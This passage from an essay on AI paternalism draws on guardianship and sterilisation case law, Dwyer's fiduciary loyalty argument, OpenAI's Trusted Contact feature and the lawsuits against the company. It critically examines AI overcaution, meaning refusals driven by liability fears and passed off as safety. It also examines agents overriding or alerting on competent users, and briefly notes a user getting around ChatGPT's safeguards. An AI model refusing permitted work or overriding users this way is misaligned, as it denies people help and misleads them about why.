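| Short message without transcripts | Least restrictive alternative | The contact learns little about how urgent the danger is |
| Removal at any time | Revoking a power of attorney | The user does not need capacity to do it |

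The feature compares fairly well with these safeguards. The teacher picked her brother, so a mistaken message to him does less harm than one to a relative she would never have told. OpenAI can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need without her consent. The warning also lets her call him first, which may be better for both of them than a message from a company.

Without an error rate, though, the teacher cannot tell how likely her brother is to get a false alarm, or no message when she needs one. OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". It could publish how many notifications it sends, and ask users and contacts a week after each one whether the concern was real. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3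 2026* that it has not listed the figures the report will contain.

Trusted Contact may also miss cases. It builds on the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested in 2026. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and no parent account got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI said that linking accounts takes several hours and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute's director replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced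 no alerts. Nobody has published a similar test of Trusted Contact, and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by commissioning one.

### Removing a contact during a crisis

A self-binding directive stays in force during a crisis, but the teacher can delete her brother from her settings at any time, including just after ChatGPT warns her that it may write to him. This makes the feature much weaker for the people who most need it. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes this may well remove a brother to spare him the worry.

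Letting users remove the setting freely is still probably the right default. OpenAI has not established that the teacher lacks capacity, and many suicidal people have capacity. She may also have a good reason for removing the setting that no reviewer could know about, for example that her contact is her husband and he has started hitting her. Locking the setting would achieve little, since she could open a different chatbot. More people will also sign up if they can leave.

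OpenAI could offer a stronger version to users who want one. When the teacher nominates her brother, she could choose a 24-hour delay on removing him, with an exception if she says she no longer feels safe with him. She could still get around the delay, but only by lying, and a day is long enough for some crises to pass.

### NPR's search for the feature

None of this helps people who have never heard of Trusted Contact. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how users learn about it. She used ChatGPT herself but had never seen the feature mentioned, nor had her editor or several other users. A colleague opened a new account on her phone. The app prompted her to choose a voice but didn't mention a contact. When she asked about the feature by name, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged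 the feature only when Chatterjee insisted.

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, which the colleague was using. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress, which is a poor time to ask. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the set-up simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. People who had struggled with suicidal thoughts told her in focus groups that they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Even after a user chooses someone, that person has up to a week to accept.

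A company spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. OpenAI does not appear to have published any since, or any evidence of whether the messages help. The trials of advance directives suggest that uptake will stay low if users have to find the setting themselves. OpenAI could ask every adult once, at sign-up, whether they want to name someone, and offer to help them decide whom to choose and what to tell that person.

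### Limits users could set for themselves

Gamblers have used advance consent on a large scale. Through GAMSTOP, a free scheme that covers every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain, a gambler can shut himself out for six months, one year or five years, and he cannot cancel early. The companies don't have to decide whether he has capacity when he tries to bet, because they are only refusing his business.

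Some people get around these exclusions. Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff (2020) surveyed Swedish online gamblers and found that 38% of those who had joined the national scheme had gambled despite it. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed people who had barred themselves from Missouri's casinos years earlier, and half of those who had tried to get back in had succeeded. Most of the people interviewed had still cut down their gambling. Some would have improved without the scheme, since people who exclude themselves have already decided to stop. But even an imperfect barrier may help someone keep to that decision.

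Softer limits have done less well in at least one good test. Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues (2019) prompted a random group of a gambling site's new customers to set a deposit limit. These customers were more likely to set one than unprompted customers, but lost about as much over the next three months. A user who sets a limit because an app suggested it may choose one too high to change their behavior.

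AI agents could offer similar limits on other decisions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users can write Custom Rules, with a separate check before the agent acts. The decorator who bets after midnight could write a rule against payments to betting sites. The widow in Leeds could have agreed, before she met anyone online, to let her agent tell her bank about any large payment to a new account. Changes to such limits could follow British gambling rules, under which a customer can lower a deposit limit at once but must wait at least 24 hours to raise it.

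A night-time delay might have been the most useful for the woman with the £30,000 order. Suppose she had told her agent in the spring to hold until noon any payment over £1,000 made between midnight and 7 a.m. At 4 a.m., the agent could have applied the rule without working out whether she was manic, jet-lagged or just excited. It would have told her about the rule and when the payment would go through. If she was well, her order would only have been delayed by a few hours.

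A rule like this works because it specifies an action, an amount and a time, all of which the agent can check without judging her state of mind. It should expire after a year or so unless she renews it, since a limit that suits her as an employee may be a nuisance once she runs a business. Rules about messages to other people need more care because nobody can take back a message once it is sent. She should name the recipient, approve the wording and be able to cancel at any time.

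A user might instead tell his agent to stop him whenever he is about to do something stupid. The agent should not treat this as consent to any particular override, because it would have to decide for itself what counts as stupid. It can ask him, while he is calm, which decisions he has in mind.

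## Who may hold the power, and for whose benefit

Suppose the woman's agent holds her £30,000 order until noon, as she told it to in the spring, and the company that makes the agent also runs an online marketplace that her new shop would compete with. The delay may still be good for her, but she would want to know whether the company was protecting her savings or its own sales.

Lawyers deal with such conflicts of interest through the duty of loyalty. It binds a fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. A trustee, for example, generally may not buy the trust's house, even at a fair price, because nobody could be sure whose interests he had in mind when he decided to sell. Judges have applied much the same duty to parens patriae, most clearly in a case where a loving mother had something to gain.

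### Eve and her mother

Eve was 24 and had a mild to moderate intellectual disability. She also had extreme expressive aphasia, which kept her from expressing her thoughts, so even a psychiatrist could not tell how much she understood. At a school for disabled adults she grew close to a male student, and they talked of marriage until the school put a stop to it. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she would have to bring up the baby herself. The mother asked a court in Prince Edward Island for authority to consent to Eve's sterilisation.

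Nobody represented Eve at the first hearing, although the judge had asked a government department to do so. He still refused the application. A majority of the province's appeal court allowed it, and the court later approved a hysterectomy. By then Eve had an official guardian for the case, and he appealed on her behalf.

In *Re Eve*, the Supreme Court of Canada considered who would benefit under each argument for sterilising Eve. Justice La Forest sympathised with her mother's worry about raising a grandchild, but held that the power "cannot be used for her benefit". Of the arguments about Eve herself, one was that giving birth would traumatise her, but nobody had shown that it is more stressful for disabled women than for others. Another was that she would cope badly as a parent. La Forest cited studies that found disabled parents as fond of their children as other parents are, and he regarded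 their financial difficulties as a social problem that many other parents share. A third was that a hysterectomy would spare her from managing her periods, but he thought major surgery was clearly excessive for that purpose.

A judge can later change a bad custody order, but this operation would have been irreversible. La Forest ruled out non-therapeutic sterilisation altogether because he thought a court could never safely find that it was for the person's benefit. He also rejected the argument that the operation would give effect to Eve's own right to choose, because other people would be making the choice for her.

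Nothing in the judgment suggests that Eve's mother was selfish. La Forest warned judges against being misled by "this all too human mixture of emotions and motives", which is hardest to recognize when the person asking is sincere.

### The English answer in *Re B*

The House of Lords faced a similar request the following year. Bates's *Sterilising the Apparently Incapable, Further Thoughts and Developments* describes the case of B, a 17-year-old in local authority care. She had epilepsy and the mental age of a child of five or six, and she would never understand how sex leads to pregnancy. The only pill her doctors could suggest had a 40% chance of suiting her alongside her other drugs, and someone would have had to persuade her to take it every day, even when she was violent. A Caesarean would have been dangerous because she tore open her scars. Her mother supported the sterilisation, and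 the Official Solicitor, who represented B, opposed it. B would soon turn 18, after which no English court could consent for her.

All three courts that heard the case allowed the operation. Lord Hailsham found La Forest's conclusion "totally unconvincing" and thought it unreal to speak of a right to reproduce for someone who could not know what childbirth was. Lord Bridge thought asking whether surgery was "therapeutic" would lead to an "arid semantic debate" and distract judges from the girl's interests. But Lord Oliver insisted that the case was not about the convenience of her carers or the anxieties of her family.

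The two courts agreed about loyalty but disagreed about whether judges could apply it case by case or needed a flat prohibition. Bates points out that B was much more severely disabled than Eve, and both results may have been right. The Lords' approach suits a court that hears from someone like the Official Solicitor, who had nothing to gain and argued against the operation at every stage. The Canadian rule works better when the decision-maker has personal interests, because nobody has to work out which motive prevailed. AI users rarely have a disinterested advocate like the Official Solicitor, so flat rules seem safer for anything a company cannot undo.

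### Carrie Buck's hearings

Earlier American law had let officials consider society's benefit along with the patient's. A 1924 Virginia statute allowed the heads of certain state institutions to have an inmate sterilised if they thought this would serve "the best interests of the patients and of society". The Virginia authorities chose Carrie Buck for sterilisation. She was 18, had a baby daughter, and lived in the same institution as her mother.

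In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise Buck, with one dissent. Most of Holmes's reasoning concerned society, which he feared would be "swamped with incompetence". He compared the operation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Because the statute named benefits to both the patient and society, Virginia did not have to show that the benefit to Buck alone justified sterilising her.

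Buck had many of the procedural protections that Gerald Gault later lacked. The law required notice, a hearing, a written record and a guardian, and allowed two appeals. Holmes had no doubt that the law carefully considered her rights. But her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had a conflict of interest and made no attempt to defend her at trial, according to Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell*. He had once sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her.

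A competent defence might have changed a great deal. Bates cites a Virginia hospital director who later said that neither Buck nor her sister, whom the state also sterilised, would be considered intellectually disabled by modern standards. Teachers thought Buck's daughter was very bright. Virginia sterilised about 8,300 people in its mental institutions between 1924 and 1972. An AI company could similarly give users notice, reasons and two levels of appeal, and still fail them if everyone who hears the appeals answers to the company's lawyers.

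### Dwyer's case for undivided loyalty

Dwyer argues that judges and scholars still move between two ideas of parens patriae without noticing. Under the fiduciary conception, only the interests of the person who cannot decide may influence the decision. Under what he calls the special heed conception, officials must give that person's interests proper attention but may weigh them against other people's. A New York court took the second view in 1976 when it authorised the sterilisation of a severely disabled woman. It said its decision "must reflect the welfare of society, as a whole", though it mainly had to balance her freedom against her need for treatment.

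Dwyer's argument begins with what competent adults may decide alone. A man with diabetes, for example, may decide whether to take insulin. His death would devastate his family and might save his insurer money, but a liberal state would not weigh these effects and then order him to take insulin or to forgo it. Dwyer calls such choices Private Matters because they concern a central part of the person's own life and do not threaten others with harm.

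Dwyer concludes that parens patriae must be a separate role from the police power, one in which some people's interests do not count. If it were only the police power applied to children, officials could weigh everyone's interests when deciding whether a sick child should be treated. They might forbid the treatment because her parents' religious objections and the insurer's savings together outweighed her life, which almost nobody would accept. The state could avoid this by staying out of children's medical care, but then nobody would protect a child whose parents refused treatment. Dwyer considers also counting the interests of a favoured few, such as parents, but finds no principled way to include them and exclude a grandmother or a neighbour who did more of the caring.

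This rests on the moral premise that using people as instruments violates their dignity, which they keep even when they cannot reason. The state may enter the private lives of people who cannot reason only because they have needs they cannot meet, so it may go no further than those needs require. Dwyer asks readers to imagine losing their own faculties. Few would agree in advance to let the state experiment on them, even if it promised to do them no serious harm and to benefit many others.

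A utilitarian can reject that premise and weigh everyone's welfare. Dwyer replies that this would also leave no objection in principle to doing the same in decisions about competent adults. The reply is incomplete, as he partly concedes, because a utilitarian can say that competent adults usually know their own interests best and that others do not. Dwyer claims only that loyalty follows from the respect for individual rights that most liberal societies profess.

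A harder objection is that few people live only for themselves. Competent parents give up sleep and money for people they love, and some donate a kidney, so a guardian who considers only the ward's own welfare may give her a more selfish life than she would have chosen. The legal scholar Scott Altman has similarly argued that anyone deciding for a child should consider the child's love for her parents. Dwyer answers that love is too vague to guide an official, and that parents who love a child would not want the state to sacrifice her for their sake. He notes that the law lets guardians of incapable adults make modest gifts that do no harm and match what the person used to give.

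If a grandmother with dementia always sent her grandson £50 on his birthday, her guardian can keep sending it, because the gift expresses her own values. The grandson's wish for £5,000 is not a reason to send more. Similarly, an AI agent should not treat a user's generosity as a sign of impaired judgment just because it leaves the user poorer.

A legislature can decide for everyone's sake how much to spend on care, since Dwyer does not claim that loyalty entitles anyone to unlimited resources. An official must then choose the available option that is best for the person. An AI company can divide its decisions similarly. It may decide for commercial reasons not to offer mountain bookings, but if it offers them and then stops one man from booking "for his own good", it should consider only his good.

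### Loyalty to someone who can decide

Dwyer's argument covers only people who cannot decide for themselves, but most AI users can. For them, loyalty mostly means helping with what they are trying to do. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to define this help precisely. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who measured how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. He called these doings and beings functionings.

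In their notation, a person *i* has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c* and social conditions *s*. A way of using the resources, *f*, produces a set of functionings *b*:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

A person's freedom is the range of things they are able to do and be, and it can shrink as their body changes. A two-storey house, for example, may no longer give someone safe shelter once she becomes frail. An AI system assists someone only if it helps that person advance plans that matter to them. London and Heidari contrast assistance with unjustified paternalism and with exploitation.

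In these terms, refusing to book the huts takes the same resource from the sighted climber and the blind one, but only the blind man's *Q* shrinks much.

### What a company stands to gain

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes among its goals both preventing serious harm to users or others and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. It acknowledges that its goals can conflict. A company is entitled to protect itself, and the document discloses that OpenAI does, but a user who gets a refusal cannot tell which goal produced it.

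The legal risk is large. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In October they added the allegation that the company had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had got around its protections.

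Many more suits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These complaints give only the plaintiffs' side.

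Liability can make a company more loyal to its users by giving it a financial reason to prevent injuries. But companies almost never have to pay for protecting people too much. A climber's family may sue if he dies, but nobody will sue if an AI agent talks him out of a trip he would have remembered all his life. A company trying to limit its legal risk will therefore tend to refuse too much.

A company that earns more when people keep talking has a financial reason not to intervene. It may hesitate to tell a lonely user to ring a friend, or to suggest that a woman writing at four in the morning stop and sleep. Legal risk can also discourage a company from looking for danger, because closer monitoring makes it harder to claim that it could not have known. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a case about harm to other people, in which OpenAI argues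 that it could not have known what a user planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### Telling protection from self-defence

A company's motives can sometimes be inferred from its conduct. Suppose a winter crossing and a motorcycle tour each kill about one in 2,000 of the people who try them. If an agent books the tour but refuses the crossing, and the refusals began a month after a climber's widow sued, the danger to users cannot explain the difference.

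Another sign of a company's motives is what it does when protecting someone costs it money. A company that charges by usage loses revenue if its agent suggests that the woman go to bed. If it trains the agent to do this anyway, and stops sending her notifications that night, that is fairly good evidence that it cares about her welfare. A helpline number at the end of every sad conversation is weaker evidence, since it costs almost nothing and looks good in court.

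What a company measures may be the best evidence of whether it refuses users to protect them or to avoid blame. If it mainly wants to avoid blame, it will count complaints and lawsuits. To protect users, it has to find out what they did after a refusal. It could ask 500 willing users a week later whether they dropped the plan, found help elsewhere or went ahead with less information. If 60 went ahead with less information, the refusals may be doing more harm than good.

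These tests can't establish a single motive, because a company may have several, as Eve's mother did. Fiduciary law does not require proof of a bad motive. Dwyer notes that it generally forbids a fiduciary to use outside interests even to break a tie between two options that seem equally good for the person, partly because people easily talk themselves into decisions that suit them. The Supreme Court of Canada also said that a disabled person facing such an operation must have independent representation. An AI company could assign someone to argue for users whenever it writes a protective rule, and let that person publish an objection if the legal department overrules them.

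When a company refuses in order to protect itself, it should say so. The agent should tell the climber that it doesn't book winter routes because the company fears being sued. If it says instead that the route is too dangerous for him, he may take this as information about the snow and turn back, or he may discover that it isn't true and ignore the next warning.

### How far a company resembles a state

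Unlike a state, an AI company has no public authority. Critics can use this difference to challenge the comparison, but it does not help a company justify overriding people. A private person who takes over an adult's affairs also needs authority, whether from that adult, a court or an emergency. The requirement of incapacity therefore still applies. So does the requirement of loyalty, perhaps more easily than any other limit, because Dwyer argues that a state acting as parens patriae should itself behave like a private fiduciary.

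Constitutional due process does not apply to a company, so the company does not have to provide anyone with a lawyer or a judge. But the practical reason for notice and a hearing still applies, because users often know something the company doesn't.

Users can also leave, which Kenneth Donaldson could not do. This is a good reason to tolerate many refusals that would be troubling from a state, but it does little to excuse unwanted alerts, because by the time a user leaves, his sister has already read the message. Leaving also becomes harder over time. The woman's agent has a year of her correspondence and may have records of which bills are due and which clients pay late. She could move to a competitor, but giving it the same information might take her weeks.

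An AI cannot confine anyone, so its milder measures need less evidence than a locked ward does. But a company can prompt the state to confine someone. If it sends police to a man's flat and they take him to hospital, the state detains him based on the company's report, so the demanding standard of proof still applies to alerts.

In other respects a company has more power than the judges had. When Dr Kelley misjudged Mrs Candura, Dr Zeckel disagreed. If one model assesses millions of people, it may make the same mistake about everyone who writes in a certain way, with no second opinion unless the company provides one. Review is therefore more important, and it should cover patterns across users as well as individual complaints.

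A user who gives an agent access to his email so that it can answer invoices may also let it see what he told his doctor, his bank and his brother. Loyalty to the user should limit how the agent uses that knowledge. If it searched old messages for signs of illness, it would be using information he shared for his own convenience as evidence against him.

Control over accounts removes another barrier, the wait for a formal inquiry. The Lord Chancellor could not touch a man's property until an inquiry had taken place, but an agent can have a user's card details from the first day, so nothing physically stops it from acting before one. The limit therefore has to apply to how the agent uses its access.

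### Doctor, trustee, product maker or librarian

A state is only one possible comparison. The table sets out four others.

| Model | What it would permit when a user makes a risky choice | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Advising against it, declining to take part, and acting without consent in some emergencies | An AI holds no medical licence, and most requests have nothing to do with health |
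| Trustee | Refusing instructions about the user's property if they would harm the user | A competent user has not given up control of that property |
| Product maker | Building warnings, limits and safe defaults into the product | The maker designs for a whole population and does not know the person |
| Librarian | Finding what the user asks for, and keeping the request private | A librarian does not spend the user's money |

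Doctors seem the natural model for conversations about illness, and they have useful habits, such as explaining options and respecting a competent refusal. But patients let doctors take risks with their bodies partly because a regulator can strike off a bad one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. They allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive. A company that gives its chatbot a doctor's manner invites users to rely on it as they would on a doctor, and should not do so without comparable checks.

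The trustee model would give AI companies more power over users than it seems to. A trustee can refuse a 30-year-old beneficiary who wants all the money at once, because the person who set up the trust gave the trustee that power. If AI companies were trustees in this sense, they could refuse to release a user's own savings. A competent user's agent is more like an attorney acting with her permission. The company should be as loyal to her as a trustee would be, but it should not have a trustee's discretion unless she has asked for it through a rule she set herself.

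Treating the company as a product maker justifies much of what is uncontroversial, such as sensible defaults and testing before release. It gives almost no support for judging an individual's state of mind. A saw maker fits a blade guard and prints a warning, but doesn't contact the buyer's family. One serious drawback of this approach is that a maker who fears lawsuits may design everything for the most fragile possible user.

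### The case for treating adults as adults

That drawback is the main concern of *The case for treating adults as adults*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE. FIRE was responding to suits by adults who said that long conversations with ChatGPT had caused them delusions and distress. In one, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that missing safeguards drove him deeper into his delusions. FIRE calls such cases tragic but fears that if they succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might trigger their most vulnerable users and treat capable adults "as if they are on suicide watch".

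FIRE argues that a chatbot is a means of expression, like the printing press, and that its output is speech rather than a product. American courts have long refused to hold musicians or broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their work on people who chose to listen. Adulthood includes the freedom to be wrong, and a government allowed to decide which ideas are too dangerous for adults will probably abuse that power. This argument is close to the librarian model, and it is persuasive for information and ideas. Novels about despair have helped many readers, and a company that removed the subject for everyone's safety would do those readers a disservice.

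The argument is weaker for a system that replies to its user. A rap album plays the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot can adapt its replies to one man's delusion for nine hours. American law has not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that they were. The argument is also weaker when an agent transfers £30,000, because it is then taking an action rather than expressing an idea.

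FIRE's argument also limits governments and courts more than it limits companies. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a company may have its own right to refuse to say things, even for patronising reasons. An adult who wants a company to treat him as an adult therefore needs, besides free-speech law, either companies that accept some duty of loyalty or competitors that will serve him.

In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) makes a qualified case for more paternalism. He imagines AI-powered "Choice Engines", which the law might authorise or require, to help consumers who lack information or have predictable biases. Such people harm their future selves, and he calls these harms internalities. Suppose a man is about to buy a £400 fridge that costs £90 a year to run. A choice engine could show him a £480 model that costs £50 a year to run and would be cheaper overall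 after two years. He could still buy the first one. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things.

Help of this kind fits easily within the limits on parens patriae, since it leaves the decision with the user and needs no finding of incapacity. It is harder to ensure that the help is loyal to the user. Sunstein warns that choice engines may be biased, and that self-interested operators could use them to exploit the weaknesses the engines are supposed to correct. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. If the manufacturer pays the company £20 for every £480 fridge it sells, the recommendation may still be right, but the buyer no longer has the same reason to trust it.

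Sunstein would also let choice engines count harms to other people, such as pollution, and perhaps require consumers to consider them. That may be good policy, but it falls under the police power, not parens patriae. An engine that recommends the efficient fridge partly for the climate's sake should tell the buyer so, because he may think all the advice is for his own benefit. A company that wants to steer people for their own good should go further and refuse the £20.
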